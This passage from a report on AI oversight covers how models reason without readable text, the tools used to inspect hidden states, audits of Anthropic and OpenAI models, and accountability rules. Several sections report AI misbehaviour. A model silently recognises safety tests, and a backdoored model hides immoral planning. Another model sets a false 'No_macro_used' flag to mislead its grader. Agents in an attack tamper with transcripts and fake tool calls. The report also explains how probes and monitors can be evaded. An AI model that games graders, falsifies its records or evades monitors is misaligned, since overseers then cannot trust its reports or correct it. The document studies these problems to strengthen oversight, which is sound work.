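OpenAI's published perplexity figures fit this explanation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that the figures changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. The jump from Sol to Astra in what the models can do without writing happened in the same period. However, the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on only a small amount of text.

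The finding on reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with earlier work. The March study found that training on problems with checkable answers reduced control over the chain by more than a factor of ten, while the November study found that reinforcement learning can increase it. Both may be true, because "reinforcement learning" covers many tasks and rewards, and a reward for following instructions could easily have a different effect from a reward for correct mathematics. Predicting a model's monitorability from the amount of reinforcement learning it received would therefore also require knowing which tasks and rewards were used.

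OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. A model may write out its reasoning even when it could solve the problem without doing so, and one that can change its chain of thought on request may never do so unasked. Inc. Russia adds that in some of the tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at getting past monitors. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes whether more control lowers monitorability as an open question, but cites one study in which control predicted concealment after models had trained on documents about monitoring. OpenAI still concludes from the two proxies that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

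This account doesn't settle why Astra in particular declined. Wang and colleagues describe two competing explanations. One is that more capable models make fewer mistakes and so need less text to work through a problem, and the other is the looped architecture that Astra reportedly uses. OpenAI's study is consistent with both, but nobody outside the company can separate them, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the architecture and Astra also differs from Sol in its training. According to Infobae, Pachocki called the press report about the architecture "confused" without saying what was wrong with it. The experiments with Ouro make it unlikely that loops alone must cause such a decline, but Ouro is far smaller than Astra.

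The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* praises OpenAI's openness but argues that the company understates how much monitorability has declined. OpenAI's main reassurance is that Astra is better aligned (it behaves more as its developers intend) and that it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. If the flags depended partly on what the models wrote, Astra could have received fewer partly because it wrote less that a monitor would flag. Tests that score only the model's actions avoid this problem, but a model may still behave differently when it recognizes a test.

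### How much of the loss comes from dropping words

No experiment has measured both kinds of loss in the same frontier model, so the share each accounts for is unknown. All the declines documented in frontier models occurred while the models still wrote their reasoning in words. Astra writes in English, and its monitorability fell because it can do more without writing and has more control over what it writes. Additional depth may have contributed, but better pretraining of an ordinary transformer would have a similar effect. A rule that kept chains of thought in natural language would not have prevented the decline.

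On short tasks, an overseer who can read the hidden states may lose fairly little if the reasoning is not written out at all. The hint experiments show that written reasoning is already an unreliable guide on such tasks, and Ferreira and colleagues found that a probe could do at least as well. An overseer who cannot read the hidden states would have only the actions and the answer.

Overseers should lose the most from removing language on long tasks. Even Astra still has to write during these tasks, and monitors have still been able to use what it writes. A model that could pass vectors back to its first layer for thousands of steps would not have to write. The greater loss on long tasks is still a prediction, because the latent models in these experiments have about a billion parameters and can't do the kind of work that would test it.

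Some of these losses are also easier for developers to undo than others. A chain of thought that has become terse or evasive is still text, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* suggests that training can make it more informative again. Developers can also choose a smaller model that writes more. Inc. Russia cites earlier OpenAI research in which such a model sometimes matched a stronger model that reasoned more briefly, and was easier to monitor. But the smaller model needed more computing power, which could be expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

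## Reading internal representations directly

When a model doesn't write out its reasoning, an overseer with access to its hidden states can try to read those instead. Researchers have several tools for this, and some produce much more detailed output than others. A probe tests for one property that the researcher chose in advance, the logit lens lists the words closest to a hidden state, and a trained verbalizer generates several short paragraphs about it. A longer output gives an overseer more information if it is true, but it is harder to check.

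| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A hidden state | The probability of one property | Labelled examples kept out of training |
| Logit lens | A hidden state | A ranked list of tokens | Comparison with a known solution |
| Trained verbalizer | A hidden state | A description in English | Whether another network can rebuild the hidden state from the text |
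| Symbol codebook | A vector from a model without language | One of a few numbered symbols | Whether different inputs produce different symbols |

### Probes

The most common kind of probe takes a hidden state $h$ and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ has one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Researchers train it on hidden states from runs in which they know whether the property was present, then test it on new ones. A classifier this simple can't work out much by itself. If it succeeds, the information must already be in the hidden state in an accessible form.

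Getting labeled examples is the hard part of training a probe. Ferreira and colleagues could plant the hints for theirs, but natural cases of a model secretly planning harm are difficult to find and even harder to confirm. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) therefore trained a model to behave this way.

The model was a small GPT-2 trained with Coconut's method to reason in continuous thoughts about short stories involving a moral choice. Each story came with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Ramjee added two trigger tokens, T and O. During training, T was paired with immoral reasoning, but the answer was immoral only if the input contained both triggers.

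| Triggers in the input | Reasoning in training | Answer in training | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| O | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| T | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| T and O | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

An overseer would worry most about runs with T alone, because the answers look harmless. Adding O exposes the difference, because the model then usually gives an immoral answer to the same story. So Ramjee could label the thoughts without interpreting them.

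The probe learned to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with O alone, two groups whose answers differ. Ramjee then tested whether it could distinguish runs with T alone from runs with no trigger, two groups whose answers hardly differ. The probe was right 89.4% of the time when it read the first of the six thoughts, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell with each later thought, to 58.3% at the sixth. Ramjee concludes that the model plans the misconduct early and then suppresses it, so monitors should concentrate on the early thoughts.

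A probe that had only learned to detect a trace of T would also pass the test, because in both comparisons one group of runs contains T and the other doesn't. Such a trace could also fade from one thought to the next. In Ramjee's plots of four stories, though, the thoughts with O largely overlap those without it. This is some evidence against the trace explanation, because it suggests that a trigger doesn't always leave a strong trace. A better control would be a token as common as T that never changes the reasoning. Ramjee acknowledges that misalignment nobody planted might look different, and that larger models might spread the information out more.

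An accuracy of 89.4% would also be a problem for large-scale monitoring. If one run in a thousand were misaligned, and the probe were equally accurate on aligned and misaligned runs, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more misconduct.

Probes can also fail on unfamiliar material. Ferreira and colleagues trained probes on one set of common-sense questions and tested them on another. For SIM-CoT, which reasons in vectors, the AUROC fell by 0.25, to 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. For the model that writes its steps, it fell by only 0.05, to 0.76. In arithmetic, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or less for every version. They also note that probes are vulnerable to "obfuscation attacks", which change hidden states so that a monitor no longer recognizes them.

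### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's ordinary decoding step to a hidden state that the model would not otherwise decode, and ranks the tokens by their scores. It requires no training or labels. It suits Coconut and CODI because their continuous thoughts are final-layer hidden states, which a language model normally turns into words.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first checked whether the models' answers depended on their thoughts by cutting the thoughts off early and forcing an answer. On the logic puzzles ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts, which confirms the doubt that Coconut's control versions had raised. The rest of the study covers only arithmetic, because decoding thoughts that a model doesn't need would reveal little about its reasoning.

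In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The lens gives 30 as the top token at one of Coconut's positions, 40 at a later one and 70 at one after that.

To test this on a larger scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that searches the ten highest-ranked tokens at each position for a complete known solution. Every number has to appear before the result that depends on it. For Coconut with GPT-2, the program found a solution in 65% of the correctly answered problems, or 93% if it could also use numbers from the question. For the other three models, a larger Coconut and two versions of CODI, it found one in 8% to 17% of these problems without numbers from the question and 65% to 71% with them. These models evidently kept intermediate results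 in their thoughts but not the numbers used to calculate them. The program found solutions taken from unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five tries per problem, so it doesn't find a match for just any solution.

An overseer usually has no known solution to search for, so the researchers guessed which calculation a thought contained and tested the guess by changing the question. If a thought contains 10 × 3 = 30, then changing Carmen's 3 crosswords to 6 should change the thought's top number to 60. They tried three changes per step. With GPT-2, they could verify a whole chain of steps for 93% of Coconut's correct answers if at least one of the three changes had to work, and for 67% if all three did.

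Both methods work best when the model answers correctly, but overseers mostly want to understand its errors. The search found a correct solution in only 24% to 36% of incorrectly answered problems. The share of chains that Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers than for right ones. When they replaced GPT-2 with the larger Llama 3.2 1B, this share also fell by up to 49 points for Coconut but changed little for CODI.

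The lens is much less useful when the reasoning doesn't consist of numbers. On common-sense questions, Ferreira and colleagues got mostly short, unreadable tokens from it. SIM-CoT's decoder gave nearly the same uninformative phrase every time, beginning with "People". Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble words. A model that learned to reason in vectors from the beginning might be harder to read. Finding every step of a solution with the lens also doesn't prove that the model used those steps to reach its answer.

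### From single words to whole descriptions

A ranked list of tokens can't express a thought such as "the user may be testing whether I will cheat". LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a language model to take in another model's hidden state and answer questions about it. To produce hidden states for which they know the correct answers, the researchers plant an instruction in a conversation, for example to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. Like a probe, the method can learn only from cases with known answers.

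Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tried question-answering models of this kind at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Rewording a question shifted the models' scores by up to 10%. One model, asked about a case involving electronic locks, invented an explanation about making a brand name memorable. A model can also build a plausible answer from the question itself, even if the hidden state contains nothing relevant.

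Their own method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs neither labels nor questions. It makes a round trip from a hidden state to text and back:

1. The original model processes a text, and the researchers record its hidden state $h$ at one position and one layer.
2. The verbalizer, a second copy of the model, receives $h$ in place of a token's vector and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
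3. The reconstructor, a copy with the upper layers removed, receives only $z$ and produces an estimate of $h$.

Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2\big],$$

where $AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor can learn from this error directly. The verbalizer can't, because its output is text, like the written commands of a robot's planner. It therefore learns by reinforcement learning, writing several descriptions of each hidden state and getting a higher reward for those that allow a better reconstruction.

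The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2},$$

which is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average hidden state $\bar h$ and 1 if it is perfect. The verbalizer has never received a hidden state as input before, so at first it writes nonsense. To get it started, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize many texts, with emphasis on what a model would need to predict the next words, and trained both copies on pairs of summaries and hidden states. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

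### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. One concern was that the model might recognize safety tests without mentioning it. For each response, the team generated a description at each of 50 random positions. Another model then checked the descriptions for signs that Opus had recognized a test. If any description contained such a sign, the response counted as a case of recognition.

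In the table, the rates for the two tests and for ordinary use come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), and the figure for internal programming sessions comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

| Source of the responses | Responses with signs of test recognition |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while programming | 16% |
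| Internal programming sessions | 4% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the test for destructive actions, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The rate exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model wrote no such remark. The 4% for programming sessions is two cases out of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations.

Checking 50 positions makes the measure sensitive to errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of responses would count as positive. Errors alone probably don't explain 16% or 26%, because the rate in ordinary use is low. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using such figures only to compare situations, not as the share of cases in which the model believes it is in a test.

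Nobody can directly observe whether the model has recognized a test, so the team checked whether the measured rate changed as expected. The rate rose when they shifted the model's hidden states towards a pattern associated with being tested and fell when they shifted them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in each, though several of the changes were within the noise.

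One evaluation, a simulated blackmail scenario, didn't fit this pattern. Opus mentioned a test in writing more often than the NLA detected one. Sampling explains part of the difference, because if a remark takes up 1% of a response, 50 random positions miss it about 60% of the time. But the NLA's descriptions didn't mention a test even at positions right next to the written remarks.

The method succeeded more clearly at suggesting what to investigate. An early version of Opus sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began, and in one conversation before any obvious clue. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples with a translated question and an untranslated answer.

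They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the software that scores its answers. An automated auditor had to discover this motive. With an NLA and no access to the training data, it succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but auditors without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%. Some of the auditors without an NLA had sparse autoencoders instead. This older tool breaks a hidden state down into vectors from a learned dictionary, which researchers label afterwards (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The result also depended on the layer, because the output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not the motive.

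### Why a good reconstruction doesn't make the text true

The training objective rewards only the reconstruction. Suppose a trained verbalizer and reconstructor work well, and let $\pi$ be any rule that exchanges texts for one another, so that a description of a poem trades places with a description of a tax form. If the verbalizer applies $\pi$ to everything it writes and the reconstructor reverses it, then

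$$AR\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big) = AR(z).$$

The error is the same as before, but the descriptions are now wrong, so the loss can't distinguish a true description from a consistent code.

Training starts from readable summaries, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its original way of writing. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text while the FVE rose. The finished NLAs don't appear to use a code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

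Text can have its ordinary meaning and still be false. Given a passage on Korean history, the NLA for Opus named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the NLA's statements about general topics were right about 64% of the time, but its specific quotes and numbers were right only 24% of the time. A wrong detail can still help the reconstruction, since the name of a Korean chronicle indicates that the topic is Korean history. Deleting false but related statements hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. The reconstruction improved during training, while the rate of false statements stayed roughly level.

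*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) objects that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough to regenerate the hidden state. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly distinguishes identifying a hidden state from describing it. A number plate identifies a car without giving its colour or make. The paper cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same states better.

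Another objection is that a verbalizer might merely restate the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with three models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Each model had a different secret word. The verbalizer's output differed between the models even when they received identical text, so it must have used their hidden states.

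*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that giving a model descriptions of its hidden states can help even when the text contains all the evidence. In one test, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, had to infer an author's native language from an English essay. Across the attributes tested, the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

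### Which representations can be put into words

The NLA studies don't show how much of a model's internal state even a perfect verbalizer could put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces research on this question by comparing models to people, who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a search for hidden states that make a model more likely to say particular words.

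The ordinary logit lens works poorly in early layers, because it assumes that every layer represents information in the same way as the last. The paper's Jacobian lens corrects for the differences. It measures how a small change in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final hidden states at that position and later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

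Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and decoding the result gives a list of words that the state generally makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. During some safety tests, the list included "fake" and "fictional". In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it included "secretly" and "trick".

Only a small part of the model's internal information can be put into words. When the researchers suppressed this part, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is encouraging for oversight because complicated plans seem more likely than routine processing to use the readable part.

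The finding has limits, though. The basic lens covers only concepts that have a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly uninterpretable. Some of the information it misses could also matter for safety. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other tools can detect it.

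### Symbols from a model that never learned language

All these methods depend on the model having learned language. V-JEPA 2, the video model that can plan a robot's movements, learned from images alone, so its vectors have no vocabulary to project onto. One could attach a language model to describe them, but Liu Hung Ming (2026) objects in *Probing the Latent World* that the language model may produce a convincing description from its own knowledge of the world, even if the video model's vectors contain little of that knowledge.

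Liu therefore looked for symbols in the vectors without giving them names in advance. The method leaves V-JEPA 2 unchanged and learns a codebook of eight reference vectors $e_1, \dots, e_8$. Each vector $z$ from the video model then gets the number of the nearest one:

$$s = \arg\min_k \lVert z - e_k \rVert_2.$$

If the codebook captures something about the physical world, clips of different actions should produce the symbols in different proportions. Liu compared pairs of action categories that contrast in grip angle, object shape or movement timing. The proportions differed significantly in all three comparisons ($p < 10^{-4}$).

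But the differences were small. A symbol carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the category. If the two categories in a comparison were equally common, someone guessing from a single symbol would be right at most 61% to 70% of the time, depending on the comparison. Liu attributes the small differences to a common core of physical structure that V-JEPA 2 uses for many actions.

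The symbols also have no established meaning. "Symbol 5" becomes useful only when someone works out which physical conditions produce it, and Liu leaves that to later work. The eventual plan is for a language model to translate sequences of symbols into sentences. For now, an overseer would learn more by turning the model's predictions back into video frames, as Zholus and colleagues did, although the decoder that draws the frames could add details that aren't in the predictions.

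### What it would take to replace the text

The best argument for reading hidden states is that they can contain evidence that the text omits. During training, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used a macro in a task that prohibited them and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead one. The code shows that the variable is inaccurate, but the motive is harder to confirm, and the main evidence for it is the NLA's description.

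The same problem affects any verbalizer that reports on a model's reasoning. Researchers can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but they have no such check for a claim about a plan or a belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur at several positions and try to confirm them by other means. For example, they edit a description, convert it back into a hidden state and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the edit worked about half the time. An NLA can therefore suggest hypotheses to an investigator who has time to test them, but it is a poor basis for an automatic alarm because its claims need this further checking.

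Running the tool on everything would also take a lot of compute. Describing every position of a 10,000-token transcript at about 500 tokens each would require generating 5 million tokens. The team considers it impractical to cover much longer transcripts in full, and the long tasks where overseers most need to follow a plan can easily exceed that length. Probes use so little compute that they can run much more widely, but each one detects only the property it was trained on. A language model that monitors a written chain of thought uses less compute than an NLA and is more flexible than a probe.

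Some of this work has to be repeated for each new model. For a single layer of Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Modified versions of a model may not need a new NLA. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly modified models without retraining, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest. A new architecture or a full training run is a bigger change. All this work also requires access to the model's internals.

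At present, these tools can supplement readable text but can't replace it. A chain of thought on a long task contains results that the model has to read back to continue. An NLA's description comes from a different network and covers one layer at one position. It has no part in the original computation, so the model could carry out the same plan even if the description were wrong.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* suggests changing the model instead of improving the verbalizer. Its method, RECAP, trains the model together with simple linear readers, so that chosen facts are easy to decode from the model's hidden states. This would make the readings easier to verify, but the developer would have to decide before training which facts an overseer will need.

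## Intervention, audit and accountability without a readable record

A developer who trains a model to make certain facts readable has to choose those facts in advance, but an accident often raises questions nobody foresaw. Suppose a hospital robot is taking blood samples to the laboratory. Builders have closed a corridor and put a sign at its entrance, but nobody has updated the robot's map. The robot drives past the sign and knocks over a ladder. Whether the hospital could have prevented this, or can explain it afterwards, depends partly on whether the robot wrote down its plan.

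### Stopping the robot in time

The robot could have one of two designs that differ only in what the planner sends the controller. In one, the planner writes its route and its reason in English, and the controller follows that text. In the other, the planner sends a vector, as in Figure's Helix.

A supervisor can prevent the accident only if

$$T_{\text{warning}} > T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}},$$

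where $T_{\text{warning}}$ is the time between the first evidence of the robot's route and its entry into the corridor. Say the robot moves at one metre per second and writes "The east corridor is closed, but the samples are urgent, so go through" 12 metres before the sign. An automated monitor needs one second to flag this, a person needs five to decide and the robot needs one to stop, so there is time to spare. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes, developers can have flagged actions blocked, replaced with safer ones or held for review.

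The vector robot's route first becomes visible when it turns, perhaps two metres from the sign. That leaves time for an automatic stop but not for a person to think. The writing robot has an advantage only if it writes its plan well before it moves and includes the problem. If it had overlooked the sign and written "take the east corridor", a monitor with the same outdated map would not have stopped it.

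*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which prevents failures before or while a system operates, from oversight, which mostly detects and remedies them later. Control needs either limits defined in advance or human judgement in real time. Ordinary software could keep both robots out of any area the map marks as closed, and it would work equally well whether a robot plans in words or vectors. But the map was wrong, so the hospital had to rely on human judgement, which is where the written plan is most useful.

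Even then, a person needs a real opportunity to judge. Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include a human only to approve what the machine has already decided. Someone who supervises 20 robots and has to approve a route every few seconds would soon be approving routes without judging them, however clear the sentences are.

### What the log can establish

After the accident, both robots leave video, position data, motor commands and a record of their tool calls (requests to other systems such as lifts and doors). These records show where each robot went, what was in front of its cameras and which instructions it had received. They don't directly show whether it recognized the sign or why it carried on.

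| Possible cause | Evidence from both robots | What a written plan could add |
|---|---|---|
| The sign was out of view | Video | Little |
| The robot didn't recognize the sign | Video with the sign in view | A plan with no mention of a closure |
| The robot recognized the sign but put the delivery first | Perhaps a pause before the sign | A sentence giving that reason |
| A nurse told it to go through | The recorded instruction | A reference to the instruction |

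The remedy depends on the cause. If a nurse gave the order, the hospital can train its staff. If the robot ignored a sign it had recognized, the manufacturer may have to correct every robot of that model.

A written plan is not conclusive evidence, because models often leave out information that affected their answers, and the reasons they give can be false. The robot may have taken the sign into account even if its plan doesn't mention it.

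Investigators can test some explanations without a readable record by replaying the situation in a simulator. Suppose the vector robot enters the corridor in 18 of 20 replays with an urgent order and in one of 20 with a routine order. With the sign removed, it enters every time, even with a routine order. This would be good evidence that the robot can recognize the sign and that urgency overrides it. It would show how the robot tends to behave, but not what happened on the day of the accident. The method also works less well with a frontier language model, which may recognize the test and behave differently.

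Records of actions are only as reliable as the software that writes them. Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, reports in *Astra is hard to monitor* that the agents tampered with their transcripts and faked tool calls. He argues that agents capable of extensive latent reasoning could more easily build an elaborate false account, because their reasoning would not expose it. For the robot, this is a reason to have the doors and motors keep their own logs, which the planner can't alter.

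The hospital's safety officer, an insurer or the injured party's lawyer can read the sentence, but they would need the manufacturer's networks and tools to use the vector. An investigation that relied on the vector would therefore depend on help from a company that may be at fault.

### Correcting a sentence and steering a vector

Before the accident, a supervisor could have replaced "go through" with "wait at the sign". This correction is precise because the controller learned what such commands mean, and the supervisor does not need to know the robot's parameters. Editing the text works only if later steps depend on it, and they do not depend on the explanations that TacitVLA writes while driving.

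The equivalent for hidden states is steering. In a common version, engineers record hidden states from situations with and without some property and take the difference between the two averages. They then add a multiple of this difference while the system runs:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{closed}} - \bar h_{\text{open}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{closed}}$ is the average hidden state when the robot is in front of closed corridors, $\bar h_{\text{open}}$ is the average in front of open ones, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. If the intervention works, the robot now treats the corridor as closed.

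The side effects come from whatever else differed between the recordings. If a probe with weights $u$ detects another property, steering shifts its score by

$$u \cdot h' - u \cdot h = \alpha\,(u \cdot v).$$

The shift is zero only if $u$ and $v$ are at right angles. If builders mostly close corridors at night, $v$ also contains some of the difference between night and day, and the robot might slow down or turn on its lights as well. A larger $\alpha$ strengthens the intended change but also increases the side effects in proportion. It can also produce a hidden state unlike any in the controller's training, with unpredictable results.

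Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to steer a model towards a different rhyme and succeeded about half the time. That success rate is useful in research but too low for stopping a moving robot. Steering can, however, reach processes that the system never puts into words.

Only someone who can change the numbers inside the running model, usually the developer, can steer it. Hospital staff can still press a stop button or tell either robot to wait, but they can no longer correct the plan.

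### What auditors need when they can't read the reasoning

Auditors of a model that reasons in vectors need its weights and the original inputs so that they can run it again. Saving every hidden state instead takes a lot of storage. With 100 layers, 8,192 numbers per hidden state and two bytes per number, one token produces 1.6 megabytes, and 10,000 tokens produce about 16 gigabytes. The text of those tokens would take about 50 kilobytes.

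Recomputing the hidden states is often cheaper than storing them, and it should work for a model such as Coconut, whose continuous thoughts follow directly from its input. If a model samples its thoughts at random, as CoLaR does, the company must also save the random choices. Auditors then need tools to interpret the vectors, computing power to run them, and known cases of misconduct to test the tools on. To find out when a tendency arose, they also need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

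Even readable records can overwhelm investigators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If the agents under investigation had reasoned in vectors, the researchers would have needed another set of fallible tools to turn those vectors into text. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, the researcher Alex Mallen doubts that the investigators could have uncovered half as much without the chains of thought.

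Auditors can't use readable text they don't receive. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) notes that users of OpenAI's o3 model tended to get only a sanitized summary of its reasoning. Auditors also can't easily ask for what they don't know about. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how outside evaluators had to limit their questionnaire for AI companies to questions obviously connected to misalignment risk. They could ask whether a model had an architecture for "neuralese", but they couldn't ask the company to describe its training process in detail.

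### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI had already tried a closer arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for safety risks, and Redwood Research. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the production vulnerabilities they found.

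In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other organizations. Depending on their task, assessors can receive resources including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table summarizes the terms that thezvi sets out.

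| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about models used only internally |
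| Goodfire | Analyse the insides of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some |

Two of these assessments are directly relevant to unreadable reasoning. Apollo will examine OpenAI's claim that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. Goodfire studies what happens inside networks (interpretability), so it comes closest to auditing vectors. But thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment is more like contract work for OpenAI than an outside check.

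Apollo's terms improve on the summer pilot in one respect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. It expects to deepen the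 relationships over time. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

The lack of conversations with employees matters more if models become harder to read. Checkpoints let an assessor test how a model behaves, but employees know which unexpected results the company didn't follow up. According to thezvi, none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Under the agreements, auditors get many of the technical materials they would need, but OpenAI still has a large say in which questions they can pursue.

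### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act set rules for record-keeping and human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it has a listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or if it is one of certain products that already need an outside safety assessment, or a safety component in one. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. It isn't obvious that the hospital robot, which carries samples, would fall into either group. The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, but a high-risk system built on one would still have to comply with Articles 12 and 14.

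Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The most specific requirements apply to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. They don't have to include how the system reached the match.

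Article 14 requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely. Other articles require the organization that uses the system to assign competent people to this oversight and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

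Neither article requires readable reasoning. A vector robot with a good event log, trained supervisors and a working stop button could probably comply. Article 14 leaves some room for a stricter reading, because it makes the oversight measures depend on the system's risks and autonomy. A regulator could argue that people can't effectively oversee a highly autonomous system if they can't find out what it is about to do.

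Manheim and Homewood doubt that the oversight duty means much without a clearer definition. They criticize the Act for relying on the assumption that human oversight works, and point out that it leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight. They also note that checking logs for past errors works only if the auditor can tell from them what happened. The vector robot's log might satisfy Article 12 even if an auditor couldn't tell from it why the robot passed the sign.

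### Does accountability depend on readable reasoning?

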